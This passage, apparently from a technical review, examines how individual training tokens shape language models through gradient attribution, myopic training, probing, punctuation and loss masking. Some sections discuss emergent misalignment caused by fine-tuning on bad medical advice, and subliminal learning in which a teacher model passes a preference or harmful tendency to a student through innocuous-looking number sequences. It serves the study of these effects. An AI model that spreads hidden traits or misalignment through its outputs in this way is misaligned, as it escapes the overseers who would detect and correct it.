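On CATT, BM25 had an average recall of 0.96 on the task with distractors and 1.00 on the other two. The function names and property words appeared in both the queries and the right documents, so word matching could find those documents without using the model. The benchmark shows that using log-odds fixes a fault in gradient methods, but not that it can find evidence that word matching would miss.

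Every answer was also a single token, and each model learned only one kind of task. The best number of tokens to keep varied between tasks, and in practice nobody would have the right answers needed to tune it.

The models had also memorised their training data unusually well. They were trained on it for between 4 and 200 passes, and Yu and colleagues found that the scores of the three they tested on general knowledge had fallen from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. A model in pretraining may see a document only once or twice, so the document's tokens would often keep larger gradients and the correction might matter less.

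The fixed amount of training also makes it harder to interpret the effect of repeating a fact. TRAK's recall on the function task fell from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.07 with fifty. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy, but the models with more documents also saw each one fewer times.

### Training without the well-predicted tokens

If tokens with small final gradients taught the model nothing, training without them should not hurt it. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) tried leaving them out in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, using a 117-million-parameter model and 2.37 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

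They started from a formula for the output layer. If training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and the loss includes a penalty of strength λ on large weights, the row for vocabulary item v is

w_v = (1 / 2Nλ) · Σ_i (1[y_i = v] − p(v | x_i)) · h_i

The sum runs over all N training tokens, where y_i is the actual token, x_i is the text before it, h_i is the hidden state, and 1[y_i = v] is 1 if the actual token is v and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is the negative of the logit gradient for v, so each row is a sum of hidden states weighted by their final logit gradients. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of only 0.01 in its own row.

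Li and colleagues called a token a "support sample" if its weight for some row was at least 0.9 in size, which is equivalent to the model giving the actual token a probability of 0.1 or less. Support samples made up 54% of the training tokens, including 86% of verbs but only 20% of punctuation marks.

They then dropped the other 46% as prediction targets and trained again. For comparison, they dropped the same number of tokens at random. These are the losses on test data:

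| Targets dropped | Only the output layer retrained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 5.08 |
| Random 46% | 5.18 | 5.47 |
| All with probability above 0.1 | 5.64 | 6.57 |

Retraining the whole model without the better-predicted tokens raised the loss by 1.49, nearly four times as much as dropping random ones. A model with 774 million parameters gave similar results. So tokens that contribute little to the output layer, according to the formula, still mattered a great deal in training.

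Some of the damage is unsurprising, because the test data includes many easy tokens and a model that never trains to predict them will probably predict them badly. But the easy tokens seem to have helped with the hard ones too. On the original support samples, the model trained only on those samples had a loss of 6.43, while the model trained on random tokens had a loss of 6.17, although it had trained on only about half of them. If easy tokens did nothing for hard ones, we would expect the model trained on all the hard tokens to do better on them. Li and colleagues, however, treat the two losses as almost the same and conclude that easy tokens do little for hard ones.

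Li and colleagues argue that easy tokens prevent overfitting and help the model form its internal representations. When they retrained only the output layer, keeping some of the easy tokens lowered the loss from 5.64 to 5.13, which fits the claim about overfitting. Leaving out the easy tokens did much more damage when they retrained the whole model, which fits the claim about representations. They also probed each layer and found that later layers predicted more tokens well, but this can't show which tokens shaped those layers.

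The experiment counted even a token with a probability of 0.2 as easy, so it shows that a large set of fairly well-predicted tokens was useful, but not that any particular token with a probability of 0.99 was.

### What a small final gradient rules out

A small gradient on the finished model means that one more SGD step on the token would barely change the model. The token could still have had a large effect earlier in training, and even removing that one occurrence from the training data could have a large effect. If the model learned a fact from a single sentence and memorised it, the final gradient could be tiny, but a model trained without the sentence wouldn't know the fact.

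A small final gradient also doesn't show that the token taught the model anything. The model may have learned from other text to predict it before training on it. To tell these cases apart, we need the token's loss at each step when the model trained on it. If its probability was already 0.99 each time, it probably did little as a target. If its probability was 0.05 the first time, it produced a much larger gradient, though we would still need to know the gradient's direction.

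Training on a token can also maintain a prediction the model has already learned. Suppose training on other text lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.99 to 0.80. The factor 1 − p then rises from 0.01 to 0.20, so the next time the model trains on "Canberra", the gradient pushing the probability back up is about 20 times as large. The gradient stays small while the prediction stays accurate, but without continued training on the token, the model might gradually forget the fact.

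## What does a token teach as context for later tokens?

In the text "Canberra, Australia", the comma is easy to predict after "Canberra", so it has a low loss and a small gradient. "Australia" is harder to predict, and the model needs "Canberra", two tokens earlier, to predict it. If this text teaches the model where Canberra is, "Canberra" contributes as context for "Australia". The loss on "Canberra" measures only how surprising that word was.

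A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, computes a hidden state at every position in each layer. The model uses the states at "Canberra" to predict the comma that follows, and attention makes them available at later positions. When the model predicts "Australia" at the position of the comma, it can therefore use whatever it computed at "Canberra". Backpropagation follows the same paths in reverse, so the loss on "Australia" changes how the model processes "Canberra".

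### Three routes for the gradient

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient by the route it takes. Pick one position i and one layer, and call the hidden state there r. Let L_j be the loss on the prediction the model makes at position j. Let L_j^sg be the same loss when backpropagation treats r as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it ("sg" stands for stop-gradient). The three parts are

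direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg

pre-cached = Σ_{j≠i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^sg

and they add up exactly to the full gradient. The direct part trains r to help with the very next token. The pre-cached part trains r to help with later predictions. The shared part bypasses r altogether, but it can still change r, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

A model with a single weight θ is enough to show all three. Suppose it computes the state r₁ = θx₁ at "Canberra" and r₂ = θx₂ at the comma, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. The loss on the comma, L₁, depends on r₁, and the loss on "Australia", L₂, depends on both states. By the chain rule,

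dL/dθ = x₁ · ∂L₁/∂r₁ + x₁ · ∂L₂/∂r₁ + x₂ · ∂L₂/∂r₂

For r₁, these terms are the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the three derivatives are −0.01, −0.50 and −0.20. The gradient is then −0.71, and 70% of it is pre-cached. The direct part is tiny because the model already predicts the comma well.

The per-token gradient of "Australia" is −0.70, the sum of the last two terms. Ranking tokens by gradient size would therefore credit nearly everything to "Australia" as a target, even though most of that gradient trains how the model processes "Canberra".

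### Blocking the routes

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" and a way to prevent it, called myopic training. In myopic training, the model still reads earlier hidden states through attention, but backpropagation from a later loss stops at those states and doesn't reach the computation that produced them.

They tested it on a task in which the model receives a random number x at each position. The right output is sometimes x and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. The model never needs the sine for the current number right away, but computing it then makes later positions much easier. An ordinary two-layer model learned to do this, with a scaled error between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic model's error was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

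Rofin and colleagues blocked both routes, using myopic training to prevent pre-caching and separate weights for the first ten positions and later positions to prevent sharing. In their Majority task, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and continues with whichever token was most frequent. In Conditioned Majority, the sequence continues with the token that most often came right after "A".

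Nothing can help the model predict the random half. Even so, ordinary models kept track there of the most frequent token so far or, in the second task, of whether the preceding token was "A". In both tasks, these features were hardest to read from the hidden states of models with both routes blocked. Blocking only sharing, however, made the feature in Conditioned Majority easier to read than in the ordinary model. This is how often the models got the first token of the second half right:

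| Task | Ordinary | Separate weights | Myopic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 100% | 76% | 76% |

The Majority task takes one step of attention, to count the tokens. Conditioned Majority takes two, because the first layer has to mark the tokens that follow "A" before the second can count them. The marks don't help predict the next random token, so the model has to learn to make them from later losses. The myopic models still did better than guessing among three tokens, presumably with some cruder method.

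### Squares that don't affect the next move

Blocking a route changes the whole training run, so Rofin and colleagues also measured the routes in ordinary training. Let w be the direction in which a feature can be read from the hidden state, θ the parameters at some step and θ* the final ones. They define the mismatch

R = ½ · (w · r_θ − w · r_θ*)²

and the influence of one part G of the gradient as the dot product ∇R · G. They add this up over all of training, correcting for Adam. It is much like TracIn with a feature in place of the query, and a positive total means that the route helped to build the feature. The method needs two identical training runs, because w and θ* are known only after the first.

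They applied it to a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Earlier work had shown that such models represent the state of the board. A square is relevant to the next move if swapping the colour of its disc would change which moves are legal. These are the 95% confidence intervals for each route's influence:

| Route | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
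|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct route had no clear effect on irrelevant squares, but the model still learned to represent them, less well than relevant ones. At the interval midpoints, sharing added 6.4 to the total for irrelevant squares, pre-caching added 1.8, and the direct route subtracted 1.0, which gives 7.2. So the model seems to represent a currently irrelevant square mostly because the same kind of square matters at other positions. The intervals come from a single training run and 16 central squares, so they don't show how much the result would vary between runs.

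### How much this matters in ordinary text

Pre-caching may be less important in language than in these tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of context. Their explanation, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that what the model computes to predict the next token is usually useful later too.

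The gap was larger in bigger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models had already been trained normally, so part of the gap may come from myopic training disrupting what they had learned.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in a much smaller model. A four-layer network trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This is hard to reconcile with a gap that grows with model size, but they trained for only 1,000 steps, so the myopic model may have been learning more slowly. Simple grammatical features, such as parts of speech, were about as readable in the myopic model as in the ordinary one, but pre-caching did contribute to the feature for how far through the story a token came.

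Wu and colleagues also compared gradient sizes in a 410-million-parameter model. Throughout training, the part of the gradient that trains each position for its own prediction was larger than the part that trains it for later predictions. They conclude that the immediate prediction dominates training. That holds for gradient size, but Conditioned Majority shows that a model can fail at a task without the signal from later predictions, which comparing sizes wouldn't reveal.

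### What a probe can show

Most of these experiments used probes to find out what a hidden state contains. To train a linear probe for parts of speech, we run a trained model on text whose words are labeled, for example as "noun" or "verb", and record the hidden state h at each word. Without changing the model, we fit a matrix A and a vector b so that softmax(Ah + b) gives the right label a high probability. We then test the probe on new sentences.

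If the probe is accurate, the information can be read from the hidden state. However, the probe may have learned part of the task itself. If it can identify the word from the hidden state, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control. For the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, they found:

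| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe looks slightly better on the real task, but it could have memorised nearly everything. The control can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. A linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6%), but more selective (31.4).

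*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the hidden state may still be informative about the control task even when the labels are random. This seems right, since a hidden state that makes the word easy to identify also makes the word's random label easy to learn. Low selectivity can therefore come from the model as well as the probe.

The right control also depends on what a probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's reasoning into another run would work. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by probing for sin(10x), which a linear probe can't compute from x.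 If the probe can read the sine from the hidden state, the network must have computed it.

### Removing what the probe found

A model may also not use information that a probe can read. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's final hidden states, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with deleting the same number of random directions:

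| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words right before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Where a phrase starts was easy to read from BERT's representations, but BERT predicted words just as well with that information removed. Removing part-of-speech information hurt prediction far more than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but removing those meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting as many random directions hurt nearly as much.

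They also report no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. With only six properties, that is weak evidence, and the phrase example is better support. But that example depends on the task, because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. So BERT may use phrase starts slightly.

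Neither kind of test shows which training tokens put the information there. A probe of the finished Othello model finds the irrelevant squares but can't show that they came mostly from sharing. Rofin and colleagues had to repeat the training to learn that, and even then they traced each feature to a route, not to particular moves in particular games.

### Punctuation as context

Punctuation is a good test case because models predict it easily. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found that models learn it early and end up with low loss on it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that a predicted punctuation mark becomes the model's top choice in earlier layers than a predicted noun or verb does. Ranking individual tokens by loss or gradient size would put most punctuation near the bottom.

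The hidden states at punctuation marks hold a lot of information about the text before them. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model to reconstruct all the preceding text from the hidden states at a single token. This worked best from determiners (such as "the") and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives.

That is a probing result, with an unusually powerful probe, so they also removed tokens from the models' input. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong hides a few facts in a long text. Averaged over four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

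| Removed | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Common function words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Whatever GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Removing punctuation lowered scores by one point on MMLU and four on BABILong. Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as evidence that models store context in such tokens. But words like "in" and "on" have meanings of their own, and text without punctuation is unlike most of what the models trained on. They also didn't compare this with removing as many nouns or verbs, which might well have lowered scores more.

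In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced all the punctuation within a certain distance before a target word with line breaks, or replaced the same number of random content words, and measured how much the target's probability dropped. In three models, replacing punctuation did more harm than replacing content words at only 1 of 62 distances tested. Only prepositions stood out, and only in OPT-1.3B, where replacing them did more harm than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances. Even that result is uncertain, because repeating the experiment could change the estimates by a factor of two.

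This is a poor test of punctuation in particular, because a line break is also a separator. If a model collects information about a clause at a comma, it might do so equally well at a line break in the same position.

### Looking inside the model

Changing the hidden states at punctuation marks is more informative than changing the text itself. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set hidden states to zero, either only at full stops and question marks or everywhere else. The hidden states at the punctuation were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and none of Gemma's.

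The GPT-2 result is less striking than it sounds. The prompts end in a question mark, and a model of this kind normally produces its answer from the last position, so in the late layers that position has to hold the answer whatever token is there.

The full stops are better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues copied the hidden state at the first full stop from one prompt into another, then asked the model about the sentence the state came from. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched that sentence was just over 20% for most layers but about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while in Gemma the swap made almost no difference. So some models seem to gather information about a sentence at its full stop.

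Commas can do something similar. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a direction in a model's hidden states that represents whether a text is positive or negative. Removing this direction at every token lowered sentiment classification accuracy by 38%, and removing it only at commas lowered it by 18%. The paper concludes that nearly half of the effect passes through the commas. It also measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which fell by 71% and 18%. By that measure, the commas' share would be only a quarter.

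Rofin and colleagues compared the immediate and later effects of features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They deleted one feature at a time at a single position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For a feature automatically labeled "colons or punctuation marks", the total change in later predictions was 757 times the change in the next one. For a feature that responds to articles and determiners before nouns, the ratio was about a hundredth. Such ratios can become enormous when the immediate effect is close to zero, but they suggest we shouldn't treat all small, common words and marks alike.

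### Where the information comes from

Other evidence suggests that content words are more useful context than function words. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measured how much usable information remained after parts of the context were deleted. At middle distances, deleting everything except nouns removed just 20% of it, and deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed 13%. Deleting everything except function words removed far more.

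The two sets of results are compatible if the information comes from the content words and some models then collect it at punctuation marks. Removing a comma from a finished model's input removes a place where the model learned to collect information. A model trained without commas might have learned to collect it elsewhere. So these experiments show how finished models use punctuation, but we would have to change the training text to learn what punctuation contributed as context during training.

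Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either 5 or 10. With a length of 10, the last five digits of each number are always zero, so a model soon predicts them perfectly and they have almost no loss or gradient as targets. The extra zeros also add no information about the problem.

The extra zeros nevertheless helped the ordinary model, which got 99% of the hardest problems (five digits times five digits) right with the longer padding. The myopic model got worse, falling from 39% to 5% on the same problems. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the ordinary model learned to use the extra positions for intermediate calculations because the losses on the answer digits trained it to. Myopic training blocks that signal, so the zeros only made the relevant digits harder to find.

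## What happens when chosen tokens are removed from the training loss?

The most direct test of a token's target role is loss masking, which sets the token's loss term to zero and leaves the text unchanged. If w_i is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other, the loss is

L = −Σ w_i · log p(y_i | y_<i) / Σ w_i

where y_i is the token at position i and y_<i is the text before it. Researchers then compare the resulting model with one trained on every token.

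Comparing training runs with and without the chosen tokens in the loss measures their effect over all of training, including how each step changes later ones, which a gradient norm does not. However, removing tokens also reduces the total amount of training, so what we can conclude about the chosen tokens depends on which run we compare against.

### Bad medical advice

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on wrong medical advice may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, tried to find out which training tokens cause this.

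They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on such advice. If θ₀ is the model's parameters before fine-tuning and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning made, a token's score is

score = log p(token | θ₀ + Δθ) − log p(token | θ₀)

A token whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.20 scores 2.3. For a small Δθ, the score is roughly the dot product of Δθ with the gradient of the token's log-probability. Grosse and colleagues used the same approximation for their target scores.

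The training answers contained about 409,000 tokens. The top 5% accounted for 32% of the total positive score, and the top 10% for half. Medical vocabulary was rare among the highest-scoring tokens, while words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" were common. Masud and Parvez suggest that the misalignment may come more from the advice's unwarranted certainty than from its medical content. In Llama, these words were still overrepresented among equally surprising tokens, but in Qwen they mostly weren't. Certainty is also hard to separate from content. The high-scoring tokens included pieces of phrases like "isn't necessary", and in "A scan isn't necessary", the word "isn't" may be what makes the advice wrong.

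Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same text, masking either the top-scoring 40% of answer tokens or a random 40%. They asked each model eight non-medical questions 100 times and had GPT-4o judge the answers. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuning | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
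| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. The random mask raised Qwen's rate by 1.9 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the rates vary by chance. The drops from masking the top-scoring tokens were larger, so they are probably real. But after this masking, one model gave only three misaligned answers and the other gave one, so the reported 23-fold and 36-fold reductions are very imprecise.

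### Particular tokens or less training?

The two masks removed the same number of tokens but different amounts of loss. Fine-tuning can't raise a token's probability above 1, so a token's score can't exceed its loss before fine-tuning. A token that started with a probability of 0.9 can score at most 0.11, while one that started at 0.01 can score up to 4.6. Every token with a very high score must therefore have started with a high loss. Masud and Parvez report a correlation of 0.68 between score and surprisal, and acknowledge that they didn't match the random mask for loss.

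The mask also removed most of what fine-tuning had taught the original model about predicting these answers. The top 10% of tokens accounted for 50.5% of the positive score. The next 30% are the highest-scoring third of the remaining tokens, so they accounted for at least a third of the remaining score. The top 40% therefore accounted for at least 67% of the positive score, compared with about 40% for a random mask. A random mask also leaves many similar tokens in training, so the model can still learn much the same thing from them.

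The masked models' alignment ended up close to where it started. Llama's average alignment score, out of 100, was 95.2 before fine-tuning, 74.1 after training on all tokens, and 93.5 with the top-scoring tokens masked. To check that the masked model had learned the task, Masud and Parvez measured its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, on held-out bad advice. Compared with the randomly masked model's, its perplexity was 3.7 times as high on words that express certainty but only 1.3 times as high on medical words. However, the mask probably left most medical words in the training loss, because they had low scores. The comparison also omits the model's perplexity before fine-tuning, which would show how much the masked model had learned.

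A mask chosen by loss alone might have worked just as well. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested such a mask as a way to stop fine-tuning from damaging a model's other abilities. They masked every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.4 before fine-tuning. This removed about 24% of the tokens in a set of Python exercises. These are the relative changes in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's scores:

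| Tokens masked | Other tasks | Python exercises |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| Random 25% | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| 25% with the lowest loss | −7.9% | −18.7% |
| 24% with the highest loss | +0.4% | 0.0% |

Masking the highest-loss tokens prevented damage to the model's other abilities, without using any information about which tokens caused it. But the model got no better at the exercises, so it may have changed very little. In Llama 3 8B, the same mask reduced the size of the weight change from 17.75 to 0.55. Lowering the learning rate 200-fold, with no mask, reduced the damage to Llama's other abilities from 34.7% to 1.6%.

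Smaller weight changes may not fully explain the benefit of masking. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama on all tokens but used regularisation to keep the weight change about as small, scores on other tasks still fell by 3.5% to 11%. Their results are quite noisy. One run with a reported weight change of zero still gained 2.2% on the exercises. Masking a random quarter of the tokens also helped Gemma a surprising amount, given that it should barely change the average gradient. The run with no mask may have been unusually bad.

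These experiments measured lost abilities rather than emergent misalignment. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the fine-tuning task before they become misaligned, and that stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Any mask that slows training enough might therefore prevent emergent misalignment, whichever tokens it removes. TAME's results show that the top-scoring 40% of tokens were needed for the misalignment under that training recipe, but not that the scores identify the responsible tokens any better than the loss would.

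### What a mask leaves in place

Masking a token that does harm as context may not help at all. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, tested this by giving a model two versions of its training text. The model read one version, c, as context and learned to predict the other, y:

L = −Σ log p(y_i | c_<i)

In ordinary training, c and y are the same. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in c only, in y only, or in both, and trained GPT-2-large on 9 billion tokens. Some replacements were random, like "trapezium" for "tea" in "she made tea". Others were wrong but plausible given the preceding text, like "coffee". A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 17.4 on the random replacements and 6.6 on the plausible ones.

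The random replacements did more damage to the model's predictions on clean text when they were only targets, as their higher loss would suggest, but the plausible ones did more damage when they were only context. A model can probably learn to ignore an absurd "trapezium", but "coffee" looks like real information about what comes next. This reversal also appeared in two other model families and in all three seeds where Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment.

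They then put the replacements in both versions and masked the loss at exactly the corrupted positions. When the replacements were plausible, masking didn't reduce the damage. Marking the same positions in the input, so that the model could learn to rely on them less, reduced it by about 40%. Even if masking a set of tokens makes no difference, the model may still have learned a great deal from them as context.

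Masking a token's loss can also help because the model still reads the token as context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) added an invented marker word to the training text of two versions of a 120-billion-parameter model, which differed only in whether the loss on the marker was masked. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the masked version was markedly safer. So training a model to write a single token type, rather than only to read it, can affect its behaviour much later, though nobody yet knows why it did here.

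Some methods for choosing masks mix up a token's two roles, as a prediction target and as context. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) scores each token by how well its gradient aligns with the gradient on a validation set, plus an estimate of how much the token affects later tokens' losses by serving as context. Masking the lowest-scoring tokens improves fine-tuning. But masking removes only a token's own loss term and leaves the token in place as context, so the experiment can't confirm the context part of the score.

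### Removing medicine from pretraining

The largest test of this kind chose tokens by topic. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They trained a classifier to recognise medical tokens in context, then pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered web text.

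They filtered the text in two ways. The first, loss masking, excluded the medical tokens from the loss but left them in the text as context. The second, which they call removal, masked the loss and also replaced each medical token with a marker, so the model never saw the original token. They compared both methods with deleting whole medical documents.

Removal left the largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. Deleting documents left it as good as one trained with about a 30th. Rathi and Radford point out that loss on medical text exaggerates the effect, because it measures the predictions that masking excludes from training. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their scores fell only slightly in biology and not noticeably in other sciences.

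They then fine-tuned the models on medical text and counted how many tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model. The baseline was a model trained on everything and then put through unlearning, a procedure meant to erase the medical knowledge afterwards:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining | 1 |
| Deleting documents | 1.5 |
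| Masking the loss on medical tokens | 3 |
| Removing medical tokens | 13 |

Removal was therefore about four times as hard to undo as masking. The difference gives only a rough idea of how much models learn from the medical tokens as context, because a model trained with removal has also never learned to read most medical words, which hurts its performance on medical text too.

TAME's low scores for medical words are compatible with these results. Llama had learned medical vocabulary in pretraining, so it had little left to learn about those words in fine-tuning. A score based on the fine-tuning update would not show how important they were in pretraining.

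Rathi and Radford also varied the size of the mask, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same effect on medical performance, filtering tokens consistently harmed biology performance less than deleting documents did. When they made the classifier worse by randomly flipping its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Presumably the medical tokens that the classifier missed taught the model much of what the removed ones would have.

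Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested token removal independently in *DETER* and found a smaller advantage than Rathi and Radford did. Their models trained with token removal needed 1.26 to 2.16 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover as models trained without medical documents, with the largest ratio at 1 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford's ratio was almost 9, but their largest model was nearly twice as big, and the two studies filtered different shares of the text. Glarou and Jaggi averaged over three fine-tuning seeds, which doesn't cover variation between pretraining runs.

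They also tried weights below zero. They deleted medical documents from the training text, but every 50 steps they took a step that raised the loss on some of those documents. At 1 billion parameters, this made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as deletion alone did. A model trained with masking can still learn medicine from the remaining text, whereas these steps counteract that learning.

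### Preferences hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from text with no obvious connection to that preference. For example, a teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers starts to prefer owls too. Choosing which tokens to mask is hard because no particular number appears to cause the preference.

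Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each sequence by its preference gap:

G = log P(sequence | owl instruction) − average of log P(sequence | neutral instructions)

A positive gap means that a model told to love owls is more likely to write the sequence. One experiment measured how far a single training step on each of 1,000 sequences moved the student towards the preference. It covered Qwen and Llama models, and tested a tendency to give harmful answers as well as the preference for owls. The correlation between a sequence's gap and its one-step effect was only 0.05 to 0.27.

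They then sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and how far its student had moved was 0.77 to 0.85.

Liu and colleagues explain this by how small effects accumulate over many steps. Suppose each step moves the student 0.01 towards the preference, plus 0.1 either towards or away from it at random. After one step, the random part is ten times as large as the consistent part. After 200 steps, the consistent part adds up to 2, while the random part typically adds up to about 1.4 (0.1 · √200). A small but consistent gradient can therefore have a larger total effect than a large, inconsistent one.

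But the second set of correlations also compares groups rather than single sequences, and averaging reduces noise even without more steps. If the correlation for single sequences is 0.1 and the noise is independent, averaging the one-step effects of 100 sequences in each group would raise it to about 0.7. Comparing the group averages after one step with those after 200 would show how much accumulation adds. A correlation of 0.8 from only ten groups is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95.

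Students' behaviour didn't always change in proportion to their movement towards a preference. With larger groups of 10,000 sequences, Qwen students trained on higher-gap groups showed clearly more of the preference. Among Llama students, only those trained on the top group showed a distinctly stronger preference for owls, and the frequency of harmful answers hardly varied between groups.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) removed the most obviously suspect tokens from the loss. They used on-policy distillation on ordinary text instead of numbers, with a teacher that had learned that bears are the best-loved animal. They screened the text for references to bears, so masking positions in it would have done little. But the teacher's predictions still covered the whole vocabulary, and bear-related words appeared among its ten most likely next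 tokens over a hundred times as often as before.

Tang and colleagues dropped 43 animal names from both models' predictions at every position. The loss covered only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. When the teacher and student came from the same 160-million-parameter model, the student picked up much less of the preference than with the standard loss, but still more than a control student did. With a 410-million-parameter student, almost none of the transfer remained. Some of the remaining transfer may have come through related words still in the loss. They didn't test dropping 43 other tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that would reduce transfer.

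In a different set-up, students trained directly on the teacher's numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced those numbers with random ones, drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's sequences. In the small Pythia models they tested, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. Much of the preference therefore came from slight shifts in the frequencies of many numbers, and masking any one number would probably make little difference.

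Tang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing context from the student's prompts. Each training prompt contained 10 to 20 random example numbers, which had no loss terms and carried no information about the teacher's preference. When the researchers deleted these numbers, the student's probability of naming the preferred animal rose by an average of 0.13 after ten passes through the data, compared with 0.28 when the numbers were kept. The student learned more from the teacher's numbers when it saw them with the same context the teacher had when writing them.

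### Controls for a masking experiment

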